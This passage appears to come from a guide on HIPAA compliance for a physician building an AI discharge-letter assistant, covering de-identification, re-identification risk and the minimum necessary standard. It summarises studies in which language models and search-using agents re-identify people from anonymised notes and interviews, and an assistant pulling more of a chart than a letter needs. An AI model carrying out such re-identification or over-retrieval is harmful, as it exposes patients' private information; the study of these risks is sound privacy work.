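The physician could replace the dates with day counts: surgery on day 2, apixaban restarted on day 4, low haemoglobin on day 5, discharge on day 8 and a repeat count on day 11. This is probably lawful, because a count of days is not part of a date unless something ties it to the calendar. However, OCR's answers about dates do not mention intervals. The physician would also have to calculate the day counts for a drug history by hand at the end of a shift.

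How much the loss matters depends on what the note is for. The 40 old letters show the assistant the physician's order and tone, which they can do without dates, but today's letter needs them. If the physician strips the identifiers from the notes before pasting them in, somebody has to put the name and dates back into the draft before it goes out, which uses up much of the time saved.

### Asking the chatbot to do it

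Removing identifiers by hand is a chore, so the physician pastes Mrs Doyle's original note into a personal ChatGPT account and asks for a version without the HIPAA identifiers. Even if the result is flawless, the physician has disclosed the whole note to OpenAI, because ChatGPT must receive the note before it can remove anything from it.

Under the Privacy Rule (45 CFR 164.502(d), reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*), a hospital may use PHI to create de-identified information, but it may disclose PHI for that purpose only to a business associate. HHS's *May a HIO de-identify information and then use it* explains that de-identifying is itself a use of PHI, so a business associate may do it only if its agreement with the hospital allows it. A personal account doesn't come with such an agreement.

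*AI Chatbots and HIPAA* (2026), a guide from the law firm Holland & Hart, points out that an inadvertent disclosure to an unsecured AI tool is still a disclosure. The physician may also copy the clean version into a project and believe the account holds only clean letters, even though the original is still in the chat where they pasted it.

Asking ChatGPT to check a note that the physician has already stripped is a smaller version of the same mistake. The check avoids disclosing PHI only if there are no identifiers left to find. If a date or a nickname remains, the note is still PHI and OpenAI now has it.

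A physician can lawfully use a hospital workspace to remove identifiers if the agreement behind it covers de-identification, though a physician with access to one may not need to remove identifiers from the letters at all. It is also lawful to run the model on a computer inside the hospital, so that no text leaves. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) tested a free toolkit that combines fixed rules, a model trained on clinical notes and a general language model, all running on one workstation.

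On its most thorough setting, the toolkit found 879 of 889 identifiers (98.9%) in a set of intensive care nursing notes and 95.3% in a set of discharge summaries. The second figure may understate how well the toolkit works, because the summaries came with blanks in place of the identifiers, and Burkin filled them with invented ones. Nearly all the misses were names in blanks where the context gave no clue to what had been there. Where the context did give a clue, the toolkit found 99.96% of the identifiers.

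This thorough setting also removed a good deal of ordinary text. In the nursing notes, only a little over half of the passages it removed were real identifiers. Asking the model to double-check its own work backfired in development because the model wrongly rejected about a quarter of the true identifiers. Most clinicians could not set up such a toolkit themselves, but a hospital's IT department could.

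A clinician can also ask a chatbot to write a program that removes identifiers, without sharing any notes, then run the program on a hospital computer. Burkin did much the same, using an AI coding assistant that wrote the toolkit's code but received only counts, rates and fictional examples of what the toolkit had missed.

### Loma Linda and Weill Cornell

Two academic medical centres reported incidents in 2026 that show how data can look anonymous and still fail Safe Harbor. Loma Linda University Health (2026) disclosed in a notice posted on 27 July that on 25 May, during a research study, someone had inadvertently uploaded a file of patient information to an external AI platform. The file may have included a medical record number, a date of birth and limited clinical information about orthopaedic care. The notice does not list names, but record numbers and birth dates are both among the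 18 identifiers.

An institutional review board, the committee that vets research on people, had approved the study, but that evidently did not stop the file from going to the wrong place. A clinician should not assume that approval of a project covers every tool used in it.

The notice leaves out most of what another hospital would want to know. It gives no number of patients, and The HIPAA Journal's *Data Breaches Announced by Loma Linda University Health & UCLA Health* confirms that the centre had not made one public. It also doesn't identify the platform, specify whether the account was personal or institutional, or explain how the mistake happened. Loma Linda asked for the data to be deleted, but the notice does not confirm that the platform deleted it.

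Weill Cornell Medicine in New York had a similar problem with radiology data. People there entered patient information into AI tools for research without the patients' permission and against the institution's privacy policies, according to *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* (Stempniak, 2026). *AI工具潛藏醫療隱私危機 美醫療單位員工違規上傳病患資料* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese report that relays US coverage, says this happened between 10 and 20 June. Weill Cornell found out on 6 September, suspended the research and asked for the data to be deleted.

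The data contained no names, addresses, phone numbers, email addresses, Social Security numbers or financial details, which the institution emphasised, according to Stempniak. That is fair reassurance about identity theft, but the data still did not meet Safe Harbor because it included record numbers, dates of service and accession numbers (which a hospital uses internally to identify images). Safe Harbor lists record numbers and dates by name, and accession numbers fall under its 18th item. The facility and provider names could probably have stayed, although they sound more revealing.

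The radiology data came closer to meeting HIPAA's standard for a "limited data set", which is still PHI but which an organisation may share for research, public health or its own operations if the recipient signs a data use agreement. According to eCFR, a limited data set may keep dates, towns and full ZIP codes, but not record numbers. The list of identifiers to remove has no catch-all item, so the accession numbers might have been allowed to stay too. If the researchers had deleted the record numbers and the AI company had signed an agreement, the upload could have been lawful without the patients' permission.

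### Careless users or a bad rule?

A privacy officer could reply that none of this counts against the rule, because the list explicitly includes medical record numbers. People who upload them have not read the list or have not checked the file, and rewording the rule would not fix that.

This is mostly right for the two incidents. Both probably involved structured data, in which the record number has its own column and can be deleted in seconds. The rule is very clear for that task. But sometimes people upload data without trying to remove the identifiers. 葉 also reports that an employee at a mental health facility run by Washington state repeatedly used a personal ChatGPT account to draft case summaries that contained patients' names, diagnoses and drugs. A better list of identifiers would not have prevented this. Carelessness with a file can also affect many people at once. Johns Hopkins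 alerted 3,182 patients after a worker uploaded data to an unapproved AI tool (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*).

The reply is much weaker for discharge letters, because careful people also miss identifiers in them. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) studied 100 notes from the cancer service at Texas Children's Hospital in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*. Three trained annotators had marked the identifiers and taken hard cases to an oncologist and regulatory staff. The team then ran language models over the notes, under an agreement that allowed it, and the models flagged 414 items that the annotators had not marked. An expert reviewed 49 of these and judged all of them to be real identifiers.

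The team then re-annotated the ten notes where the models and the annotators disagreed most, and the count of identifiers rose from 1,531 to 1,758. The first count was therefore 13% too low, though this is not a typical rate of human error because these were the worst notes. But the annotators had training, time and someone to ask, all of which the physician with 40 letters lacks.

The models also made mistakes. The best model overall, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 96% of the marked identifiers with a basic prompt. Of its 211 misses, 61 were local shorthand, mostly abbreviations for the hospital and names of its buildings. After Palacios and colleagues named those categories in the prompt, those misses fell to 13.

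Some of those may not have been identifiers in law. Palacios and colleagues treat a hospital's abbreviation as PHI under the 18th item. But the HHS Office for Civil Rights does not require the removal of providers' names, and it would let "Newark, NJ" stay in a note if nobody could tell whether it was the patient's home or the site of a car accident. A physician who finds the hospital's initials in every letter could read the guidance either way.

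Safe Harbor also requires every listed identifier to be removed. OCR qualifies this slightly for free text, where an identifier must be removed only if it is recognisable as one, and notes that "5/97" could be a date or a ratio. "Discharged 3/11", however, is plainly a date. The discharge summaries in Burkin's test averaged 59 identifiers each. At that rate, 40 letters would contain about 2,400, and a physician who removed 99% of them would miss about two dozen. Any letter that still contains an identifier is still PHI, and uploading it is still a disclosure.

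The rule is sound for a data manager with a spreadsheet but a poor fit for a clinician with a folder of letters. It is clear about what the clinician must do, but following it takes more accuracy than a tired person can manage. Some hospitals instead have clinicians check which account they are using, rather than remove identifiers from the text. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *AI and Generative Technology Use at CUIMC* limits anything that could identify a patient to tools approved for sensitive data, and lists those tools. Clinicians can follow this policy without knowing details of the rule such as how it treats three-digit ZIP codes.

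The physician could skip de-identification for the 40 examples by using invented letters. Burkin taught the local model with 40 short fictional notes, which made it about ten percentage points more precise in development than four notes did. The method should carry over to teaching a writing style, although that is a different task from spotting identifiers. A chatbot could draft the letters from a description of the physician's preferences, without involving any patient. This would not solve the problem for the notes that the physician pastes in for each new discharge, which have to be real.

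## Whether a stripped clinical note can still identify the patient

A note that passes Safe Harbor may still identify the patient. A former pupil who read Mrs Doyle's stripped note could probably identify her from her old job, age and broken hip. HHS accepts that even proper de-identification leaves some risk, which it calls very small but "not zero".

Of HIPAA's two methods for de-identifying data, Expert Determination requires an estimate of how likely it is that a reader could name the patient, and Safe Harbor does not.

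### What Expert Determination demands

Under 45 CFR 164.514(b)(1), an expert in the accepted statistical and scientific methods for making information unidentifiable must apply them and conclude that the risk is very small that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the information, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the methods and results that justify the conclusion, and OCR can ask to see them.

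According to HHS, OCR would judge whether someone is an expert by their training and professional experience, including experience of de-identifying health information. No particular degree or certificate makes someone an expert. A biostatistician who has prepared hospital data for release would probably qualify, but a physician who is merely good with computers would not.

HHS sets no number for a "very small" risk because the risk depends on who receives the data. A list of hip fractures by age and town would mean little to a software company in another state, but the town's pharmacist might recognise many of the patients. The expert therefore has to define an acceptable risk for each recipient. This is sensible for a planned release of data but gives a clinician no figure to check a note against.

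The expert usually works in rounds with the people who manage the data. After estimating how easily the recipient could identify patients, the expert may delete some values, replace exact ages with ranges, or shift values slightly at random, then measure the risk again. Shifting values would be a bad idea in a letter that another doctor will rely on. Some experts put an expiry date on their conclusion because computers improve and new sources of data appear.

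A physician can't do this analysis between patients, because the discharge letter is due this afternoon and the analysis would take far longer than writing the letter by hand. The recipients are also hard to identify, since they include OpenAI, any colleague who later joins the project and any app the physician later connects. Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations*, found no published way to apply Expert Determination to one chatbot prompt at a time. The method developed around sharing clinical trial data with a known recipient.

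A hospital could avoid some of the difficulty by having an expert approve a process instead of individual notes. HHS's guidance provides for determinations about the method that produced a data set, as well as about the data set itself. An expert could test a de-identification tool on a sample of the hospital's notes, specify which account may receive the output, and set a date for retesting. A physician with a personal account is unlikely to commission this kind of review.

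### Counting the people who match

An expert's estimate depends largely on how many people fit the description in a note, a number privacy researchers call *k*. If ten people fit it and nothing else tells them apart, a guess will be right one time in ten.

Suppose a 64-year-old woman lives in a county of 500,000 people, in a state of 10 million, and has a rare disease that affects one in 3,000 women in their sixties. All the figures here are invented. Each row of the table adds one detail to those above it.

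| Detail added | Matches in the county | Matches in the state |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Woman | 250,000 | 5,000,000 |
| In her sixties | 30,000 | 600,000 |
| Has the disease | 10 | 200 |
| Aged exactly 64 | About 1 | 20 |
| Has had a kidney transplant, like one in five patients with the disease | Probably only her | 4 |
| Retired school principal, like one in 200 women of her age | Probably only her | Probably only her |

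The diagnosis narrows the field far more than anything else, and Safe Harbor does not require its removal. Safe Harbor does remove the county, which raises the count from about one to 20. The transplant and the old job then bring it back down, although neither is on the list of 18 identifiers. (The old job would have to go if the physician realised that it gave her away.)

Some other bodies do set numerical limits. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (Huang, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ontario's privacy commissioner has used a risk threshold of 0.09, or about one in 11. A group of 20 would pass that test, but a group of four would not. Weatherhead and colleagues note that the US agency that runs Medicare does not allow direct reporting of any group of one to ten people.

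The table multiplies proportions as if the details were unrelated, but they rarely are. If the disease were more common among teachers, for example, more than one woman might fit the last row. An expert would use census figures or the hospital's own records where possible.

A low count is also not enough to identify anyone. HHS sets out three conditions: the details must distinguish the patient, another source must contain names, and there must be a way to link the two. A voter list might give names, sexes and birth dates, but not diseases, so a stranger who had only that list could only narrow the patient down to the state's 60,000 women aged 64. An insurer with claims data could get to 20 or fewer, and a neighbour who had heard about the transplant might not need a list. HHS also points out that voter registrations were free in North Carolina but cost more than $15,000 in Wisconsin, so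 the same data could be riskier in North Carolina.

Weatherhead and colleagues simulated what happens when a clinician describes a patient to a chatbot one detail at a time. They took 5,000 patients from a database of 133,262 computer-generated patients and disclosed up to 11 details about each, such as decade of age, sex, ethnicity, main diagnosis and main drug. None of the details was on the Safe Harbor list. After the first detail, the typical patient matched about 13,700 records. By the end, 80% of the patients matched fewer than five records and 65% matched only their own. It typically took seven details to reach fewer than five matching records, or four if the rarest details came first.

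These figures would be lower in a larger population, and real diseases cluster in ways that the simulated ones may not. But the simulation left out free text and repeat conversations, both of which a self-built assistant collects. If a patient visits three times in a year, the physician's project will hold three sets of notes, which together describe the patient more closely than any one set.

The law on this is unsettled. Each message might satisfy Safe Harbor, but a physician who realises how few people the details could describe may have actual knowledge that someone could identify the patient. Weatherhead and colleagues knew of no enforcement action or HHS guidance on this question.

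### How much people and tools miss

The head count assumes that the listed identifiers have all been removed. *Towards Automatic Generation of Shareable Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Neural Language Models* (2019) cites a 2008 study in which 14 clinicians searched 130 notes for identifiers by hand. The share each clinician found ranged from 63% to 94%.

Software varies in how many identifiers it finds. In a study of children's cancer notes by Palacios and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 96% of the marked identifiers, while two purpose-built tools, OpenMed PII and Stanford's TiDE, found 80% and 76%. TiDE would probably do better in a hospital, because it normally works from a list of each patient's known identifiers, which the team withheld to give every system the same input. DeepSeek V3.2 found 98%, but it also made 2,264 removals that matched nothing the annotators had marked, compared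 with 679 for Claude.

A tool that removes identifying details well from one hospital's notes may do worse on another's. Burkin cites a model trained on one standard collection of records that found only 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, where simple dictionary tools found 97%. A hospital should therefore test a tool on its own notes before relying on the published accuracy.

Even a tool that catches 99% of identifiers would leave about two dozen in the 40 letters. With 59 identifiers in a letter, the chance that it catches them all is 0.99 to the power of 59, or about 55%, so about 18 of the letters would still contain at least one. (In reality, misses probably bunch together in awkward letters, so fewer letters would contain one.)

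An identifier that a de-identification tool misses does not necessarily reveal who the patient is, since a stray "James" could be almost anyone. A tool with a perfect score for removing identifiers can still leave in details, such as that the patient is a retired principal with a rare disease, that might identify them. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, a British comparison of such tools, lists as a limitation that it did not measure the remaining risk of re-identification, which depends partly on the text the tools leave behind.

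### Guessing an attribute and naming a person

Many of the alarming numbers in research on the remaining risk of identification measure how well a model can guess an attribute, such as the patient's sex or neighbourhood, which is much easier than naming the patient.

*Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a New York University critique of Safe Harbor, argues that a note stripped of identifiers can still identify the patient through medical facts and through personal details that seem harmless. In its example, a note with the birth date and ZIP code removed still mentions that the patient is pregnant and loves dressage. A reader can infer that the patient is a woman, probably of childbearing age and probably from a wealthy area.

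To test the argument, the team collected 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a large New York hospital system, and removed identifiers with Philter, a widely used tool. They then trained BERT, a small language model by current standards, to predict six things from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the patient's area was rich or poor, and the year and month of the note.

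The model guessed sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time, which is unsurprising because Safe Harbor does not require the removal of words like "she" or "hysterectomy". When guessing the patient's borough, it scored 59 from the diagnosis alone, 78 from the de-identified notes and 83 from the original notes, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Removing the identifiers therefore hid little about where people lived. But even the smallest borough has about half a million residents, so a correct guess alone would not identify the patient.

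In the second stage of the attack, the simulated attacker tried to identify a patient by searching a patient database using the predictions and picking one person at random from the matches. In the attack's best setting, the chance of picking the right patient was 0.34%, or about one in 300. Guessing the most common value for every attribute gave a 0.0091% chance, so the model improved the odds about 37-fold.

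The 0.34% figure assumes that the attacker has a complete database of the hospital's patients, including insurance types and the dates of notes, which a voter list doesn't contain. Philter may also have missed some identifiers, which would make the notes easier to match than properly stripped ones. But Jiang and colleagues used a weak model and picked the final match at random, and a determined attacker would do better on both. The experiment is good evidence that anonymous-looking text still carries information about identity, but it doesn't reliably show how often an outsider could name a patient.

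An earlier experiment identified patients at a much higher rate. Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024), in *DIRI*, trained a model to match redacted notes on heart failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine to a table of those patients' details. Even after the best of three tools had masked everything it recognised as an identifier, the model picked the right patient from several thousand for 9% of the notes. But the team had selected notes that shared as many details as possible with the table, and the table came from the hospital itself, so an insider might have one but OpenAI normally would not.

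Newer attacks don't need a private database, because the model can search the web. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 fictional interviews about people's work, each based on public web pages about a real person. They removed names and other direct identifiers, then told a range of AI models to identify the interviewee with up to ten searches. The five best set-ups named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Without searching, three models could identify the person in 15% to 28% of cases from what they had learned in training. When the six strongest set-ups with search marked an answer as high-confidence, it was right at least 89% of the time, so an attacker would know which answers to trust.

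Wen and Li masked named entities, such as places and organisations, in a sample of interviews that models had been able to identify. At least one model still identified 85% of the interviews. An instruction to respect privacy worked better, cutting average accuracy from 75% to 22%, and a physician could easily add one to an assistant's standing instructions. But in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already found it while searching.

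Wen and Li's interviewees had all answered questions about themselves on Reddit and linked to their own web pages, so they were unusually easy to find. Identification rates from real interviews are lower. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) used an AI agent on 125 anonymised interviews with scientists. Of the 24 interviews that mentioned a publication, the agent found the right paper for six. Wen and Li later examined all 1,250 interviews in the same collection, which also covers other occupations, and verified matches for 43 (3.4%).

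Most hip fractures don't make the news, but some illnesses and accidents do. Palacios and colleagues cite a study of hospital discharge records from Washington state, which had no names or addresses. Using news reports about 81 named patients, the researchers matched 35 of them to their records without needing a language model. If a local paper had reported that a retired principal fell on the way home from Town Meeting, someone could identify Mrs Doyle in the same way.

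### Whether anyone would try

The usual reply is that these attacks happen in laboratories, with outside data and a motive that a vendor may lack. In *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025) support this with a review of published attacks that found only six on health data, none involving clinical text. Only one was on data that met a recognised standard such as HIPAA's, and it succeeded for about 13 people in 100,000. Ford and colleagues also found no report of harm from MIMIC-III, a collection of de-identified intensive care records that has been almost publicly available for years. Weatherhead and colleagues found no published case of anyone re-identifying a patient from a clinical chatbot conversation.

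For most patients, the reply is probably right about the vendor. OpenAI would gain nothing obvious by identifying a man with pneumonia, and it would face a scandal if it tried. But the reply is less convincing for a personal ChatGPT account than for the research databases that Ford and colleagues had in mind.

Ford and colleagues multiply three probabilities: that the tool misses an identifier, that an attacker recognises it as real, and that the attacker can get at the text. Their low estimate depends heavily on the last, because British research databases vet their users and stop them bringing in other data. When a physician uses a personal account, the vendor already has the text. The second probability also rises if the physician replaces identifiers with blanks, because a missed name then stands out. Ford and colleagues assume that the tool substitutes realistic false identifiers, which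 make a missed name harder to spot.

The vendor also knows whose account it is. A physician's name is usually enough to find the hospital, and the hospital suggests the county. In the example above, removing the county under Safe Harbor raised the count from about one to 20, and the account details could bring it back to about one. Safe Harbor's list covers only the patient's details, but an expert would have to consider the account holder's as well.

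People other than the vendor may also see the notes. A hacker could take over the account, or a colleague could open the shared project and recognise a neighbour. An abusive former partner, or anyone else looking for one particular person, already has most of the outside information needed to identify them. The lack of reported cases is only mildly reassuring, because the patient would rarely find out and the person responsible would have no reason to disclose it.

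Any estimate of the risk applies only to a particular attacker. Huang and colleagues' method makes this explicit. An auditor runs a simulated attack on documents whose subjects are known and records how high the attack ranks the right person. The auditor then uses those results to set a cut-off for new documents, so that the shortlist of candidates for each one has a chosen probability, such as 90%, of including the right person. If the shortlist for a note has only three names, the hospital should remove more detail or not release the note. The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker gets a new model or more recent web data. On that reasoning, an expert's 2023 conclusion about the risk would need checking against models that can search.

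None of this makes it unlawful to upload a properly stripped note, even for a physician who has read Jiang and colleagues. They want a different system, in which access controls get stricter as the risk of re-identification rises and patients are told that de-identification only reduces that risk. A physician could adopt a rough version now by keeping notes about patients who have rare diseases or unusual jobs, or who have been in the local news, out of personal accounts, however carefully the notes are stripped.

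### The limited data set

By 2002, HHS had heard many concerns that strict de-identification could hold back important research and public health work, according to Bricker Graydon's reprint of the rules. The limited data set, which can keep dates and towns, was a compromise. Its data use agreement must limit who may use the data and for what purposes, require safeguards, and forbid identifying or contacting the patients.

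The agreement matters because the data can be easy to link to a name. HHS cites an estimate that year of birth, sex and a three-digit ZIP code single out only about 0.04% of US residents. With the full date of birth and a five-digit ZIP code, both of which a limited data set may include, the share is over 50%. The recipient's promise therefore has to provide much of the protection that removing identifiers provides under Safe Harbor.

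A physician building an assistant could leave the dates in the notes. Dates made up 72% of the marked identifiers in the notes that Palacios and colleagues studied, so the physician would have far less to remove, and Mrs Doyle's letter would still show when the hospital stopped and restarted her apixaban. The physician would still have to remove the names and numbers scattered through the text, with the same risk of missing some.

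The purpose is a bigger obstacle, because the rule does not allow a limited data set to be used for treatment. Using the 40 old letters could count as health care operations if the hospital were doing so to improve its letters, but using today's notes could not.

OpenAI would also have to sign a data use agreement, and accepting the standard terms of a personal account does not create one. A limited data set makes sense for a research team that sends an AI company a spreadsheet of scans. But a hospital that can get OpenAI to sign a data use agreement for old letters can probably get it to sign a business associate agreement instead, which would also cover today's notes with the names left in.

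## How much patient data the assistant may be given

If OpenAI signs a business associate agreement with the hospital, the physician can lawfully send OpenAI today's notes with the names left in. But HIPAA still limits how much of the record may go with them. Under 45 CFR 164.502(b), anyone bound by HIPAA must make reasonable efforts to limit the PHI they use, disclose or request to the minimum necessary for the purpose.

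A physician can fairly easily apply a limit on patient data to a single discharge letter. The limit is harder to apply to a folder of old letters, and harder still to an assistant that can open the whole chart and store information from it.

### What the standard requires

Most of the detailed requirements in 45 CFR 164.514(d) apply to the hospital rather than to the physician. The hospital must identify which groups of its staff need PHI, which kinds each group needs and under what conditions, then make reasonable efforts to limit their access accordingly. A billing clerk might see procedure codes and dates of service but not a psychiatric consultation. For routine disclosures, the hospital can write a standard protocol that limits the amount disclosed. For unusual ones, it must set criteria and review each disclosure individually.

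This works only if somebody in the compliance office hears about a disclosure in advance, which is unlikely for a project in a personal account.

Under a separate provision of the rule, an organisation may not use, disclose or request an entire medical record unless it can specifically justify the whole record as the amount reasonably needed for the purpose. HHS's *Minimum Necessary*, a set of published answers, explains that a hospital does not have to justify each case if its written policies already do so. One paragraph in a policy can therefore give a whole class of staff access to full charts.

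The Congressional Research Service points out that the Privacy Rule treats nearly all PHI alike, including genetic information, so the standard doesn't rank information by sensitivity. The main exception is psychotherapy notes, which a provider stores separately and usually needs the patient's written authorisation to disclose. For all other PHI, the test is whether it is needed for the purpose. A physician who wants a simple rule, such as never uploading genetic results, has to get it from hospital policy or state law.

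In the 2009 HITECH Act, Congress directed HHS to issue guidance on what "minimum necessary" means. Until HHS does so, the Act directs organisations to keep to a limited data set where practicable, which can include dates and towns but not names or record numbers. HHS said in 2013 that it would issue the guidance later, but it does not appear to have done so. For a physician with old letters, the interim rule is more useful than the general standard because it specifies what to remove.

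### Whether the treatment exemption covers an AI vendor

The standard has six exemptions, and three could matter to someone building an assistant. One covers disclosures that the patient has authorised. Mrs Doyle could sign a form allowing the hospital to send her notes to OpenAI, but getting signatures from 40 former patients would take longer than writing 40 invented letters. Another covers the data required for HIPAA's standard electronic transactions, which includes the fields in an insurance claim but not a free-text letter appealing against the insurer's refusal to pay.

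The third exemption covers disclosures to, or requests by, a health care provider for treatment. It does not cover uses. When the physician reads a chart to treat a patient, the minimum necessary standard still applies, through the access that the hospital has given to physicians as a group.

Mrs Doyle's letter goes to her regular doctor, a provider who will use it to treat her. The exemption therefore applies, and the physician could lawfully send that doctor the whole chart. The notes that the physician sends to OpenAI to get the letter written also serve her treatment, but OpenAI provides no health care, so on a plain reading the exemption doesn't cover those notes.

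The exemption from the minimum necessary limit is narrower than the general permission to disclose PHI for treatment. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *HIPAA Privacy Rule in Focus* (2025), OCR confirmed in August 2025 that providers may disclose PHI for treatment to value-based care arrangements, in which payment depends on patients' results. That permission depends on the purpose of the disclosure, but the exemption also depends on the recipient, so an upload can be a permitted treatment disclosure and still be subject to the limit.

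The exemption can arguably be read more broadly. A business associate works on the provider's behalf, so a hospital could treat the assistant as the physician's instrument. When the assistant fetches a chart through the physician's login, the physician is in substance requesting it, and a provider's request for information for treatment is exempt. It would also be odd if the physician could send the entire chart to another doctor but had to limit how much of it a tool under contract could use to help draft the covering letter.

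The text doesn't support this very well. The same section names business associates in the duty but not in the treatment exemption. It also refers to requesting PHI "from another covered entity or business associate", so a physician who opens a chart at their own hospital is using PHI rather than requesting it, and uses for treatment are not exempt.

OCR has issued no HIPAA guidance on AI that settles which reading is correct. The broad reading would benefit vendors and hospitals, which would have less to document, while the narrow one would benefit patients. A cautious privacy officer would probably adopt the narrow reading because it is safe under either interpretation. It also fits the rule's wording better. The physician need not lose much data under it, since the standard allows whatever the letter needs, but the hospital has to decide what that is and write it down.

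### The final Privacy Rule of November 2026

OCR's director, Paula Stannard, said in April 2026 that changes to the minimum-necessary standard were under review. They were part of a proposal that HHS's *HIPAA Privacy Rule and Care Coordination* dates to 21 January 2021, and the final rule followed on 19 November 2026. It takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. Pennic's *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026) explains that organisations then have 180 days to comply, until 19 July, and longer to revise some vendor agreements. The old standard still applies to an upload made this month.

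The proposal contained a new exception to the minimum necessary standard for health plans' case management and care coordination. Slides from the Privacy + Security Academy (2025) list it among the proposal's main changes. In July 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine still said only that the final rule might include it. A health plan should confirm that HHS kept the exception, and in what form, before relying on it.

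The answer makes little difference for the discharge-letter assistant. Health plans wanted the exception because they are not providers, so the treatment exemption doesn't cover information that a hospital sends them to help coordinate a patient's care. OpenAI isn't a provider either, but the exception would not cover it because it isn't a health plan.

A new permission, 45 CFR 164.506(c)(6), could also affect what assistants write. It lets covered entities disclose PHI without the patient's authorisation to social services agencies, community organisations, home-based care providers and similar bodies to coordinate an individual's care. Gayed gives the example of an insurer's care manager who needs to talk to a housing agency because a diabetic patient is missing appointments over a housing problem. An AI company that drafts letters is not a similar body, so the permission doesn't cover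 sending notes to OpenAI.

Suppose a hospital patient, Mrs Doyle, can no longer manage stairs, and her physician asks the assistant for a letter to a housing agency. The assistant has learned from 40 letters to doctors, so it puts the diagnosis first and lists every change in medication. A patient's regular doctor should receive all of that, but the agency only needs to know that she can't climb stairs and when she is leaving hospital. It doesn't need her haemoglobin level. Because the agency is not a health care provider, the treatment exemption doesn't cover the letter. The physician can reduce the problem by instructing the assistant to always ask who will receive a letter, but still has to read the draft with that reader in mind.

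The rule also deals with sharing health data with apps, as Hughes reports, but these apps belong to patients. Pennic describes the new definition of a "personal health application" as covering consumer apps that no covered entity or business associate manages. Mrs Doyle may have her records sent to an app of her choice, but that does not let her physician send them to a chatbot.

HHS's stated aims for the rule, as GAO reports them, are to improve patients' access, improve the coordination of care and reduce burdens on providers, and they do not include AI.

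### One note, 40 letters and a live chart

In the first and simplest case, the physician pastes Mrs Doyle's note into the hospital's workspace and asks for a letter. Which details the assistant needs depends on the kind of letter. The table uses six details from her note to compare three tasks a clinician might give the assistant in the same week.

| Detail in the note | Letter to her regular doctor | Appeal to her insurer for a rehabilitation stay | Leaflet on hip exercises |
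|---|---|---|---|
| Dates apixaban stopped and restarted | Needed | Probably not needed | Not needed |
| Low haemoglobin and transfusion | Needed | Needed if they slowed her recovery | Not needed |
| Lives with her son | Needed | Needed | Useful if he will help her |
| Her son's phone number | Needed only if her doctor should call him | Not needed | Not needed |
| Pacemaker serial number | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
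| Started teaching in 1955 | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

For the letter to her doctor, the minimum necessary standard is a more sensible filter than Safe Harbor because it keeps the apixaban dates, which her doctor needs, and removes her old job, which her doctor doesn't need. Safe Harbor did the opposite. The physician can also apply minimum necessary with ordinary clinical judgement, without memorising a list.

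The "reasonable efforts" standard also leaves some leeway. OCR would probably not pursue a physician who pastes in the whole note, including the patient's teaching career. A hospital could go further and have its record system add the patient's name and date of birth after the physician approves the draft, so that OpenAI never receives them.

Shortening a patient's note doesn't make up for a missing contract, so clinicians may not send even three carefully chosen lines to a personal account.

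The second case is the 40 stored letters. The assistant could learn the physician's style from invented letters, so the minimum amount of PHI it needs is arguably none, even in a workspace with a signed agreement.

Real letters contain awkward situations that nobody would think to invent, such as a patient with 12 medication changes or a diagnosis that the team never settled. The physician can copy these situations into an invented letter and leave the patient out. If that is too much work, the next best step is to use the limited data set that the HITECH Act's interim rule calls for.

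The number of letters is also hard to defend. The physician chose 40 because a Pro project holds 40 files, a limit unrelated to how many examples the assistant needs. It would be better to start with five letters, compare the drafts, and add more only if the drafts improve.

The amount of stored patient data then grows with use. Each new set of notes may be the minimum needed for that day's letter, but the chat remains saved after the letter is sent. The minimum-necessary standard covers using, disclosing and requesting PHI, but it doesn't set a deadline for the physician to delete it. European law does limit how long an organisation may keep personal data. After a year, the project will hold details of about 290 patients, including the original 40, even though the physician never pasted in too much on any single day.

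In the third case, the physician connects the assistant to Epic and types "draft the discharge letter for Mrs Doyle". Her chart might go back 20 years. The Epic link opens only charts that the physician may already see, which satisfies the part of the standard on access by role. But this doesn't settle how much of the chart should go to OpenAI for one letter. If the assistant retrieves an old gynaecology note that the physician would only have scrolled past, a copy leaves the hospital and may stay in the saved chat.

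It is also unclear who judged which notes were necessary. The physician asked for a letter and did not choose which notes to fetch. The rule lets a hospital trust certain requesters, such as another covered entity or a professional on its own staff, when they say they are asking for no more than they need. But a language model's search for every note since 2006 comes with no such assurance, and nobody could hold the model accountable for one.

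The hospital therefore has to set the limits in advance, for example by restricting which types of record and which dates the assistant can search. Stanford's ChatEHR lets the clinician narrow both before asking a question. This is a good arrangement as long as the narrow setting is the default, because clinicians in a hurry probably won't restrict the search themselves each time.

The chart may also include records from other hospitals. The United States has a national framework for exchanging records, called TEFCA, which links health information networks. Network for Public Health Law's *The HIPAA Minimum Necessary Rule in the Age of Data Modernization* (2025) lists treatment among the purposes for which providers can use it. If the hospital requests Mrs Doyle's outside records to treat her, the request is exempt from the minimum necessary rule, so her entire history may end up in the chart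 that the assistant searches. When the assistant passes part of that history to OpenAI, the hospital makes a separate disclosure to a company that is not a provider, and on the narrow reading the rule applies to that disclosure.

### Finding a purpose for a general tool

The "minimum necessary" standard limits data to what a purpose requires, so someone has to know the purpose before applying it. A hospital records clerk usually knows it. For example, if a lawyer asks for records about a car accident in 2024, the clerk sends the pages about the accident and leaves out the patient's childhood asthma.

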